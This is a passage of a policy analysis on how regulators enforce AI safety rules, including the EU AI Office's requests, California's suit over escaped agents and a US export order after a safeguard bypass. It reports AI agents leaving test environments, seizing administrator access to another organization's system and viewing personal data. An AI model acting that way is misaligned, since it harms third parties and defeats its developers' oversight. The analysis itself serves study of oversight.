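Suppose a full answer to the AI Office would cost a developer €5 million in staff time and embarrassment, and the fine for a misleading answer is €300 million. The developer sees a 20% chance that the office would discover the deception. If it expects a fine in half of such cases, the expected cost of misleading the office is €30 million, and a full answer is much cheaper. If it receives the same request but expects a fine in only 5% of such cases, that cost falls to €3 million, and a developer that considers only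 money will mislead the office.

The FDA's trial reporting program had no credible maximum penalty, and the threat to exclude large drug companies from Medicare was too harsh to be believed. Threatening to ban a leading AI model in Europe has some of the same weakness, because businesses and public agencies there would lose a tool they rely on. A threat to restrict one model, or to require a specific safeguard before its next release, is more credible.

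The office's size also affects how seriously developers take it, since they can judge from its staffing how much it can investigate. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, and Agence Europe reported in June that 40 of the office's 140 employees worked on safety. That is enough for a serious investigation of one or two developers, but probably not enough to test every new frontier model.

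The timing of the EU's access to Anthropic's most powerful model is an encouraging sign that the new powers made the Commission more persuasive. Before August, OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a model on its own initiative, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no agreement, The Decoder reported. In June, Virkkunen pointed out that access would become mandatory in August where necessary. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) appeared on September 10, less than six weeks after the powers took effect. But Anthropic had already offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency by June, so it may have agreed even without the new powers.

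There is also a serious objection to using the pyramid for catastrophic risks. Neil Gunningham and Peter Grabosky argued in *Smart Regulation* (1998) that gradual escalation is inappropriate where a first failure could be irreversible. An AI office that begins with a polite letter about containment is assuming it will have time to escalate if the letter fails. The act allows the Commission to take stronger action immediately if it sees a grave enough risk, but an office used to starting gently may be slow to recognize such a case.

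### What a quiet, wide start tells developers

When an authority brings a public case against one company, all the others learn that it is willing to punish. Each recipient of the August requests learned that the office knew about it and expected a written answer, but nobody learned how likely a fine was. In the deterrence model, the requests raised developers' estimates of the chance of scrutiny much more than their estimates of p, the probability of a penalty. Because the Commission didn't name the recipients, the requests also did almost no harm to their reputations.

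Judging by the FDA's letters and the notices to paper mills, such steps do little to deter companies that don't receive them. This matters less for AI, because there are so few frontier developers that a regulator can easily write to all of them.

Starting with many developers also lets the office compare their answers. If five developers describe how they contain risky tests and four of them use continuous monitoring, the fifth will find it hard to argue that monitoring is impractical. Nor can a developer easily complain of being singled out, as OpenAI did about California. MLex reported in July that the office planned to begin this way, first taking up problems common to many providers, such as safety and security.

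The drawback of a questionnaire is that it encourages paperwork. Mätzler lists what the office now expects providers to have done, including drafting documentation, appointing a representative, and signing the code or meeting its requirements another way. A company could do all of that without testing a model any differently. The October questions are harder to answer with a policy document because they are about what happened and what the company changed as a result.

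In the second round, the office also went from questioning many companies to questioning two. Like California's suit, that could encourage other developers to keep incidents quiet. Google's escape resembled Anthropic's and became public three weeks before the scientific panel's special meeting, yet reports of the October requests name only OpenAI and Anthropic. The office may have questioned Google separately, or already had the answers it needed.

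### The providers' replies

OpenAI and Anthropic have answered the October requests. On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of the two companies, which could open in December or January, according to Stanciuc. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it was assessing the replies. If the investigations open then, the office will have gone from its first general letter to a formal case in about four or five months. Ireland took more than six years to fine Google over location data, but that was the length of a whole case, and the Commission's would only be starting.

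Little else about the requests is public. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately respond in August when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. No developer appears to have said publicly that the requests changed its safety practices, and the Commission has apparently not said how many of the 30-odd companies have since published their training data summaries. The number of published summaries would be the easiest of these to check, since the summaries are supposed to be public.

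Some changes match the office's questions. OpenAI's November agreement with four outside evaluators covers the kind of access the office asked about in August, and its new monitoring of internal tests addresses part of the October request. But OpenAI introduced that monitoring before the office sent its first letters, and California was investigating the company when it announced the agreement. The requests may have made such commitments harder to abandon, because OpenAI has presumably now described them to an authority that can fine it for a misleading answer.

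## The US order that withdrew Anthropic's models

On the evening of June 12, 2026, the US government took two of the most advanced AI models off the market, seven weeks before the European Commission could fine any AI developer. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. Fable 5 was open to the public. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was available only to selected organizations for defending against cyberattacks.

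### The order and its legal basis

The department's letter barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to the models without a license, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, but he did not explain what those users might do with them. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic disobeyed, according to Freifeld and Shepardson's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

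The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs an export license. Such letters are confidential and take effect at once, without public rulemaking. The department had used them to block sales of advanced chips to China, but this was the first time it had enforced export controls on access to an AI model, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). The department also cited a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

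It is doubtful that this power covers a chatbot. A Fable 5 user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never receives the model itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that export regulators have treated cloud computing as a service outside their rules, and have said that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can train its own model on Fable 5's answers, so access gives some of the technology away. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible on its face, but notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

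A customer sued over the order on June 23. The department withdrew the controls a week later, so the courts may never decide whether the order was lawful.

### The disputed bypass

Officials acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

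Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later reported that Fable 5 had produced a working demonstration of only one attack, and that every other model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

Both accounts come from interested parties. Anthropic's is more specific, and the government could refute it by running the same comparison. But officials had reason to worry about any bypass, because the safeguards on Fable 5 made up most of the difference between it and Mythos 5. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* argues that if users could easily get around those safeguards, the risk would be large enough that governments would intervene if another technology posed it.

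The government's decision to act only against Anthropic is harder to explain. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release. Officials reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking ability. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic. According to the R Street Institute, President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using the company's models because it would not drop contract terms barring their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. This does not prove that the order was retaliation, but lawyers at rival companies had to consider the possibility.

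### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic's engineers met officials almost daily. On June 26, Lutnick allowed a list of organizations to use Mythos 5 again. He wrote, without elaborating, that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

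In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests and blocks them. Anthropic says that it stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless coding work. The company made four broader commitments:

- to give government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards
- to tell officials quickly about serious bypasses
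- to provide staff and computing power for joint research
- to help develop a voluntary security standard for the industry.

Some of this continued earlier work, so the order didn't cause all of it. Anthropic had also doubled the number of people working on Fable 5's cyber safeguards in the month before the launch.

The new classifier at least changed the product rather than a document. If Sacks is right about the bypass, the classifier closed a dangerous gap, but if Anthropic is right, it mostly made the model worse at routine defensive work.

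### High cost, no published standard

Export controls can cost a developer far more than the state AI laws can. Fable 5 was unavailable for about 18 days, so losses of more than about $56,000 a day would exceed SB 53's $1 million maximum penalty for one violation. Anthropic very probably lost more than that, since it described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, although many customers could switch to its older models. The order also took effect within hours, whereas California's lawsuit over OpenAI's escaped agents may take years.

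Other developers, however, could not tell from the order how weak a safeguard had to be to justify a withdrawal. They learned that the government was willing to act and what it could do to a product. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's letter *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had judged all models by the same standard and what guidance other developers could rely on. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the "diversion risks" when he lifted the controls, but that phrase does not give other developers a standard to test their models against.

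Anthropic has proposed part of a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Anthropic could benefit from this scale, because the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right. The standard would still give developers and officials specific criteria to debate.

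### OpenAI's limited release

On June 26, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved. Two White House offices had asked for the restriction, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* agreed to the request but objected to making such a process "the long-term default". OpenAI launched the model publicly on July 9, after the Commerce Department's AI testing center did more tests and OpenAI sent experts to Washington to answer questions.

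Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the company had planned an open launch, so the request changed its plans. It is less clear how much the action against Anthropic contributed. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it certain that OpenAI "took note" of Anthropic's treatment. That is very likely, and the order probably made it harder for OpenAI to refuse the request. But a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models. OpenAI also gave a safety reason for a phased release, citing uncertainty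 about how people might use the model's improved hacking skills.

The order also does not explain all of GPT-5.6's safeguards. OpenAI reported using more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for bypasses that work across many kinds of request. It described several weeks of this testing, some of which probably took place before June 12.

Other developers had also begun cooperating earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI had let the government test models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, and Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to do so in May 2026, according to a *May 6 Roundup* of AI news. Little is known about how their talks with officials changed after the order. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), a summary of Politico's reporting, reports that some people in the industry long for the kind of regulation they had under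 President Biden. Because these companies had welcomed a hands-off government, the reaction suggests that unpredictability bothered them more than rules did.

### The unpublished framework

Ten days before the order, Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to create a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. The executive order stated that nothing in its section on the framework authorized mandatory licensing. In late June, OpenAI executives said the framework did not exist yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

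The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework relies on voluntary cooperation and leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run. The thresholds for coverage come from a classified testing process, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). In September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for information about the framework (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026).

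In *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, 2026), Conner calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. He lists several things outsiders still don't know, including which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters in Europe, where the AI Office can demand access to a model to test it.

Some of this secrecy may be justified. A detailed account of how the government tests hacking ability could help an attacker. The developers that take part may also know the rules even if the public doesn't. If so, they have had more guidance since August than Anthropic had in June. But outsiders can't check whether officials apply the rules equally. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, warns that a president could hold back one company's model while letting a favored competitor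 release its own.

### Attention or favor

On one reading, the June order achieved what a small fine never could, because every developer of a model with strong hacking skills now has to consider that the government might withdraw the model within hours. The Information described a "new normal" for companies about to release their most advanced models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded that developers now effectively need approval, and so did the Center for American Progress, which usually disagrees with the foundation about technology policy. On this reading, a company that expects officials to look for weaknesses will look for them first.

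The less hopeful reading is that developers learned to stay on good terms with officials. Becker's inequality helps to explain why, once we drop its assumption that the government never punishes a careful company. If c is the probability of punishment for a careful developer and p the probability for a careless one, carelessness pays when

G > (p − c) × F

Suppose a withdrawal costs $500 million and a careless developer has a 10% chance of suffering one. Precautions are worth up to $50 million if they eliminate that risk, but only $10 million if they reduce it to 8%. An order that seems arbitrary can therefore frighten every developer while giving them little reason to be careful. If better relations with officials would cut the risk from 8% to 2%, those relations would be worth $30 million, three times as much as the precautions.

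Anthropic's experience suggests that c was not close to zero. The company says it had tested its safeguards for thousands of hours with the US and British governments and others, and still had to withdraw its models over a narrow bypass. It also argued that every developer's safeguards have such weaknesses, so applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases.

The same action can win officials' favor and reduce risk. OpenAI's experts in Washington may have improved the company's standing with officials, but they also helped the government test the model. So far, there is evidence that the order and the later request changed when developers released models and to whom. There is much less evidence that either strengthened rivals' safeguards, and none that a rival neglected safety to please officials.

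### How long will state enforcement last?

A Federal Trade Commission inquiry into several AI developers, reported in September 2026, is more conventional than the order. Because it covers several companies, it is also harder to mistake for a grudge against one. The inquiry is only a first step, but if it leads to settlements, other developers could study them, as privacy lawyers studied the commission's earlier ones.

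The federal government could also weaken the states' cases. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws by March 11, 2026. In *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, the law firm Jenner & Block expected California's laws to be among the likely targets.

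Overriding a state law takes an act of Congress or a court ruling that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. An executive order can't do it alone. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and Congress does not appear to have passed an override since. The June 2026 executive order did not address overriding state laws, as Davis Wright Tremaine noted, but in May the administration was still pushing for a national framework that would override them.

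The possibility that Congress will override state law can weaken deterrence even if it never does, because state cases take years. In the earlier example, a 9.5% chance of a $1 million fine had an expected cost of about $95,000. If a developer also sees a 40% chance that Congress will cancel the law before any judgment, the expected cost falls to $57,000. SB 53 is more exposed to an override than the laws behind the current suits against OpenAI, because an override limited to AI-specific rules could end a developer's duty to follow its safety framework without affecting California's suit.

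## Which first case would do most for safety

No authority has yet sued or fined a frontier developer under SB 53 or the EU's AI Act. Prosecutors choose which violations to pursue, and ten earlier enforcement episodes offer some guidance on that choice. Five of the ten concern AI, and most of those are undecided.

When an episode involved several actions, the table lists one of the better documented ones. The clarity ratings are judgments about how easily a company could have known it was breaking a rule.

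| Case | Conduct targeted | Speed | Cost to the firm | Clarity of the rule | Remedy | What other firms did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper mills, 1988–1996 | Discharges above a permit limit | Over 5 months from violation to fine | $48,000 on average | High | Fine | Violations across the state fell by about 64% for a year |
| Volkswagen, 2015–2017 | Software that recognized the emissions test | About 2 years from published road tests to settlement | Over $23 billion | High | Fines, buybacks, monitor | Hino apparently kept falsifying data |
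| Drug marketing, 2004–2012 | Promotion for unapproved uses | About 4 to 9 years after the conduct | $430 million to $3 billion | Medium | Fines, compliance agreements | Most large rivals also paid penalties, often for older conduct |
| Trial reporting, since 2007 | Missing results | Over 13 years from the law to the first public notice | No fine | High | Letters | On-time reporting stayed near 41% |
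| Google's cookie banner, 2022 | Refusing cookies was harder than accepting | 11 months from warning to fine | €150 million | High | Order with a daily penalty | More French sites added reject buttons |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Training on personal data without notice | 10 days after a data leak | Four weeks offline; a court annulled the later fine | Medium | Conditions for returning | Google kept Bard out of the EU for two months, perhaps for other reasons |
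| OpenAI's framework, 2026 | Alleged breach of its own promises | No public action in 10 months | None | Low | None | Some wrote separate, softer frameworks for the law |
| California's suit, 2026 | Escaped agents and safety assurances | 4 months after the attack | Undecided | Low | Court orders sought | Too early to tell |
| EU requests, 2026 | Security, testing and escapes | Weeks after the powers began | Staff time | Mixed | Written answers | No publicly known change |
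| US order on Anthropic, 2026 | A way around a model's safeguards | 3 days after release | About 18 days of lost sales | None published | New classifier, early government access | OpenAI limited a release at officials' request |

### Patterns and exceptions

Companies usually comply when an authority asks for something specific and easy. OpenAI met Italy's conditions within a month, Google added the buttons that the French regulator had ordered, and most trial sponsors answered the FDA's letters. But companies tend to do no more than they are asked. Google, for example, left its sign-up page unchanged. OpenAI apparently didn't add its missing risk tiers, though it easily could have, but that request came from a nonprofit that could not fine anyone.

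Quick penalties have a better record than large ones. Small fines issued within months reduced violations at other paper mills. Volkswagen and the drug companies paid billions years later, and some competitors broke similar rules anyway. Speed may not explain the difference, because cheating on emissions tests was far more profitable than neglecting a pump at a paper mill. Rivals learned little about how careful to be from the fastest action in the table, the order against Anthropic, because officials published no standard.

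It also matters whether violations show up in reliable data. Mills reported their own discharges every month, while Volkswagen's cars passed the only test that regulators ran. Good data isn't enough, though. Anyone can look up which trials are missing results, but the FDA has never fined a sponsor and nearly 30% of results are still missing.

The most expensive changes AI developers have made so far, such as OpenAI's training pauses, followed accidents. Fear of lawsuits may have contributed, but no developer had paid a fine over an escaped agent.

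### Eight minutes of revenue

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $7.6 million an hour. SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, which equals about eight minutes of that revenue.

The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its annual turnover, which is about $2 billion for four such quarters. If a developer sees a 10% chance of the maximum penalty, the expected cost is $100,000 in California and about $200 million in the EU.

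These figures are illustrative, because the EU uses the previous year's turnover and Anthropic's was much smaller in 2025. For a company growing this fast, a fine imposed a year later could be several times larger, which may offset some of the usual disadvantage of delay. The Commission would also reserve the maximum for serious violations.

Suppose better containment would delay a release by a week and cost Anthropic 1% of that week's revenue, or about $13 million. A $1 million fine would not make the delay worthwhile even if it were certain, but a 0.7% chance of a $2 billion fine would. A prosecutor in California who wants to change a decision of that size therefore has to rely on publicity, court orders or proving many violations.

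### Six possible first cases

The next table scores six possible cases from 1 to 5, with higher scores better for safety. A high score for "Hard to answer on paper" means that rivals could not protect themselves just by writing a document. The total, out of a maximum of 35, counts that column and closeness to severe risk twice, because winning a clear case does little good if the lapse was minor or if rivals respond only with paperwork.

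| First case | Clear rule | Chance of winning | Close to severe risk | Effect on candor | Hard to answer on paper | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed or late-reported incident | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 28 |
| Harm from poor containment | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 27 |
| Retaliation against a whistleblower | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 24 |
| Failure to follow its own framework | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 21 |
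| False safety claim | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| Missing or late document | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 17 |

A first case against a developer that concealed an incident would do most for safety. The law sets exact reporting deadlines of 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent threat, according to the California State Assembly. The developer's own logs and messages would show when its staff knew. Other developers would need people and software that notice incidents in time, and a new policy alone wouldn't provide these. Because the offense is failing to report, developers would also lower their legal risk by reporting incidents.

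Unfortunately, such a case may not arise under SB 53 for years. The state thought even the Hugging Face attack fell below the reporting threshold, so developers can lawfully leave most escapes unreported. Ziosi and colleagues argue that California must ensure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and lowering the threshold would be one way to do that. The European Commission is better placed for now because it could fine OpenAI or Anthropic for a misleading answer to its questions about containment breaches, though nothing public suggests that either company gave one.

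A case about poor containment would be closer to the danger, and rivals could respond only by changing how they run tests. But no statute defines adequate containment, so a court would have to judge it under broad ideas such as nuisance and unfairness. Such a case also scores low on candor because the evidence may come from the defendant. The California Attorney General's office relies partly on escapes that OpenAI disclosed or admitted in its complaint against the company. The office also alleges misleading assurances and stonewalling, so its suit combines three of the six types.

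A retaliation case would protect the employees who are most likely to know about a hidden problem. Drug companies' illegal marketing came to light largely because their own staff reported it. SB 53 protects employees who work on the most serious risks, but its penalty section doesn't list retaliation, so the attorney general would probably have to use the Unfair Competition Law or leave the employee to sue. Employers nearly always give another reason for a dismissal, but once the employee shows that speaking up contributed to it, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Other developers could respond by allowing safety staff to speak freely, or by setting up a hotline that employees don't trust.

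The bottom half of the ranking includes most of what SB 53 penalizes. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency partly because it holds developers to their safety commitments. Transparency does this only if somebody enforces the commitments, which is the best reason to sue a developer that ignored its framework. But the dispute over OpenAI's safeguards showed how unclear a framework can be, and a successful suit could lead other developers to promise less.

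A suit over a false claim carries a similar risk, because the easiest response is to have lawyers review every public statement. Such a suit would do more good if the claim were about something anyone could check, such as a test score, because a developer whose customers expect the score would have to publish an accurate one.

A case over a missing document is by far the easiest to win. Other developers would respond by checking their own publication deadlines. That has some value, because outsiders can't check an unpublished framework, but a letter with a short deadline might achieve the same thing.

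These scores are rough. With equal weights, retaliation would move up to second and the missing document to fourth, although concealment would stay first.

### The argument for putting containment first

The best argument for a different order is that a developer could report every escape on time and still run careless tests. Reporting helps officials understand the danger, but it doesn't stop an agent from breaking into a hospital's network. A containment case would address the carelessness directly. It could also reach a developer that avoids learning about escapes by not monitoring its agents. A concealment case couldn't, because that developer would know of no incident to conceal. And since California already has a containment case, it would be odd to wait for a rarer kind.

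Containment trails by only one point, and its rank depends partly on which penalties California seeks. If the state sought penalties for missing monitoring but not for escapes that OpenAI found and reported itself, as research on self-reporting suggests, the candor score might rise from 2 to 4. That would bring the total to 29, the highest of the six.

### Whom to sue

California sued OpenAI, which had the largest known escape and had published a lot about it. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the company had released detailed technical and independent reports since the attack. Other developers might conclude that these reports made OpenAI an easier target. They would be less likely to think so if the state showed that OpenAI's precautions had been worse than theirs.

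A careful defendant is a poor choice even if the case is winnable. Punishing one increases c, the chance that a careful developer is punished anyway, which reduces the reward for being careful. A notoriously careless company isn't ideal either, because its rivals can tell themselves they are different. The most useful defendant is probably a respected developer that fell clearly below its competitors' practice on one important point. To find one, an authority has to know what the competitors do, which is a good reason to send information requests to all of them first.

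The choice of first case must also look fair. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to allow certain military uses of its models. In August a federal court largely agreed that the government had retaliated (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A month later, appeals judges sided with the Pentagon in a split decision, which Anthropic is still contesting. If other companies' lawyers think a company was punished for its opinions, they will advise their clients to be careful about expressing their own.

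The authority could reduce that suspicion by pursuing two developers at once over similar conduct. If one had reported an escape and the other had hidden one, it could seek a much smaller penalty from the first. Their rivals would then learn how much reporting an escape reduces the penalty, which they couldn't learn from a single case.

### Remedies other than money

Because the cap on fines is so low, the terms of a court order or settlement could matter far more than the payment. The obvious term to include is an outside audit. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates wanted audits in the California and New York laws, but neither final law requires them. A settlement could still require an audit of the one developer involved.

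An audit limited to documents would have the same weaknesses as drug companies' compliance agreements. The auditor should be able to inspect test environments, read a random sample of agents' logs and arrive without notice. The experiment in Gujarat suggests that someone other than the developer should choose and pay the auditor, under rules the court approves. If this arrangement cost the developer $5 million a year, that would be five times SB 53's cap but only about 40 minutes of Anthropic's revenue.

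The practice could spread without further lawsuits. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard of the three state laws. Illinois will require audits from 2028, so a developer that must hire an auditor there anyway may see little point in resisting one in California.

A court could also order a developer to send the attorney general regular incident reports, covering escapes too small to require a report under SB 53. The reports should include the number of risky test runs and the share that the developer monitored, so that close monitoring doesn't make a developer look worse than its rivals.

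The third remedy is a published account of what went wrong. Privacy lawyers learned what the FTC expected by reading its complaints and settlements, and OSHA's press releases improved safety at workplaces that had paid no penalty. An agreed statement of facts, with hacking methods removed, could show AI developers what the state expects and improve safety at companies that weren't penalized. Companies will resist because admissions help private plaintiffs, so the state may have to accept less money in return. That would be a good trade, because the penalty for each violation equals only eight minutes of revenue.

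### What a defeat would cost

A court defeat can do lasting damage, as the *Caronia* decision did to prosecutions over drug marketing, but the extent depends on why the authority loses. If a judge finds that one developer did monitor its tests, its rivals still have to follow the rule. If the judge decides that frameworks are too vague to enforce, the whole industry is free of that duty. Such a ruling could also weaken enforcement outside California, because the three state laws have nearly identical definitions and requirements.

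If prosecutors respond by starting with a case they can't lose, winning it will reveal very little. If rivals think a legal theory has a 90% chance of surviving in court, a victory can raise that estimate by only 10 points, while a defeat would lower it by 90. If they think the chance is 50%, either outcome shifts their estimate by 50 points. An easy win over a missing document mostly shows that the office is willing to sue, which rivals already learned when it filed.

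This is a reason to accept some legal risk, though not to take a reckless case. A sensible compromise is a case with strong facts and one contested question, such as whether a developer's public framework binds its internal tests. Settling avoids a defeat but leaves that question open for the next defendant.

### Eight lawyers and an election

The complaint against OpenAI names eight state lawyers under Bonta. Others surely helped, and the eight may have other cases, but that is still a small team for a case against one of the world's richest companies. Before SB 53 took effect, Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. The office needs such people because a lawyer can't judge from a developer's logs whether an agent was properly contained.

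The state will have to compete for experts with the developers it regulates, which can pay much more. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one member of its writing group has joined the California office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser to the project has joined OpenAI. These are only three people, but the state and the developers evidently need the same expertise.

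Limited staff affects which case makes sense. One lawyer could probably handle a case about a missing document, but a containment case could occupy the whole team for years, and other developers may reasonably expect less attention during that time. From January 2027, New York and Illinois can enforce similar laws, so the states could share the work. One joint investigation would use fewer experts than three separate ones.

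Most state attorneys general are elected, so they have reasons to prefer a famous defendant, a sympathetic victim and a large settlement before the next vote. Child-safety cases offer all three, while a case over a late incident report offers none, and the public may never understand why the report mattered. A fired safety researcher would attract more sympathy, so a retaliation case might be the easiest of the top three to sustain politically. Elections can also encourage difficult cases, because voters worried about AI may reward an attorney general who takes one on.

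Political incentives also influence how a case ends. An official who wants to announce a result before leaving office may accept a large payment and a vague promise. A demanding audit makes a duller headline, and its benefits may not appear until the official has left.

### How to tell whether developers have updated

Outsiders can't see a company's lawyers revise their estimate of p, but they can see some of the consequences. The safest approach is to record what each developer does before a case, then look for changes afterward that match the conduct in the complaint. For example, a suit over containment should affect how rivals run tests. If they only rewrite their privacy policies, something else probably caused the change.

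Safety frameworks are the easiest evidence to collect. In December 2025 Anthropic became the first major company to publish a plan for complying with SB 53, as Wu (2025) reported in *Anthropic’s Plan to Comply With State AI Law*. Anthropic said the law ensured that companies' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". The company describes capability tiers for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for sabotage and loss of control. After a case, researchers could check whether a developer had added a measurable threshold or a required safeguard to such tiers, or had replaced one with "as appropriate", which could make even a longer framework weaker.

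System cards provide better evidence because they describe what a developer did with a particular model. Useful signs would include tests by outsiders, the share of internal use that the developer monitored, and results that made it delay or restrict a release. Incident reports are harder to interpret, because an increase in reports after a lawsuit could mean more accidents or more honesty about them.

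Release and training dates are public but easy to misread. At the start of September 2026, Anthropic paused some training after Claude had taken unauthorized actions, although it had earlier said it would not need to pause if its guardrails were followed (Mills and Sabin (2026), *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). OpenAI had already halted some of its own training (Nolan (2026), *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). If California had sued in late August, Anthropic's pause would have looked like strong evidence of general deterrence. The same caution applies to Anthropic's later delay of at least six weeks, which did follow the suit (Associated Press (2026), *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns*).

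### What Anthropic told investors

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed to go public with its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). American securities law requires such a filing to describe the main risks to the business, and investors can sue over misleading statements or important omissions. The company therefore has a strong reason to mention legal threats it might prefer not to discuss.

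The most concrete disclosure about enforcement is that the FTC sent Anthropic a civil investigative demand, a compulsory request for information, that month. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the demand covers consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security. Anthropic also warns that it could face claims for product liability, negligence and failure to warn, including claims over harm caused by autonomous agents. It adds that the law has not settled whether AI systems are products or services, which could affect how much it owes.

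Another warning concerns enforcement that has little to do with carelessness. Anthropic says its views on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. In the deterrence model, this warning is about c. It fits Anthropic's experience with the June export order and suggests that the company's lawyers do not think good conduct alone will protect it.

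The filing also describes failures that SB 53 apparently did not require Anthropic to report. Four models left their test environments and reached real computer systems during sessions of 10 to 34 hours. One found a stored password, took administrator control of another organization's system and viewed a person's data. Almazora calls these failures previously undisclosed, although they resemble the escapes Anthropic had already reported from tests with an outside partner. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected and found no evidence that the models tried to evade oversight.

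Anthropic also told investors that it had put off training its next base model for more than a month to strengthen its defenses against theft. The European Commission had asked developers about theft in August, but no public evidence connects its inquiry to the delay, and Anthropic has its own reasons to protect such valuable models. Anthropic warns in the filing that pauses like this could delay revenue and let competitors get ahead, which is a rare written acknowledgment of G, the gain from not stopping.

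Frank warnings to investors can hurt a company in other legal cases. Nolan quotes Anthropic's statement that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline". This statement helps protect Anthropic if an investor later claims not to have been warned. But a prosecutor could use it to show that Anthropic knew about the danger, as California has done with OpenAI's warnings about cyberattacks.

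Risk factors are weak evidence of how likely a company thinks a penalty is. Lawyers list almost everything that could go wrong and seldom attach a probability. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. But the section from Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, runs to 50,400, so length is a poor guide to danger. Mowshowitz considers such filings mostly boilerplate. He also thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety, as a company selling shares might.

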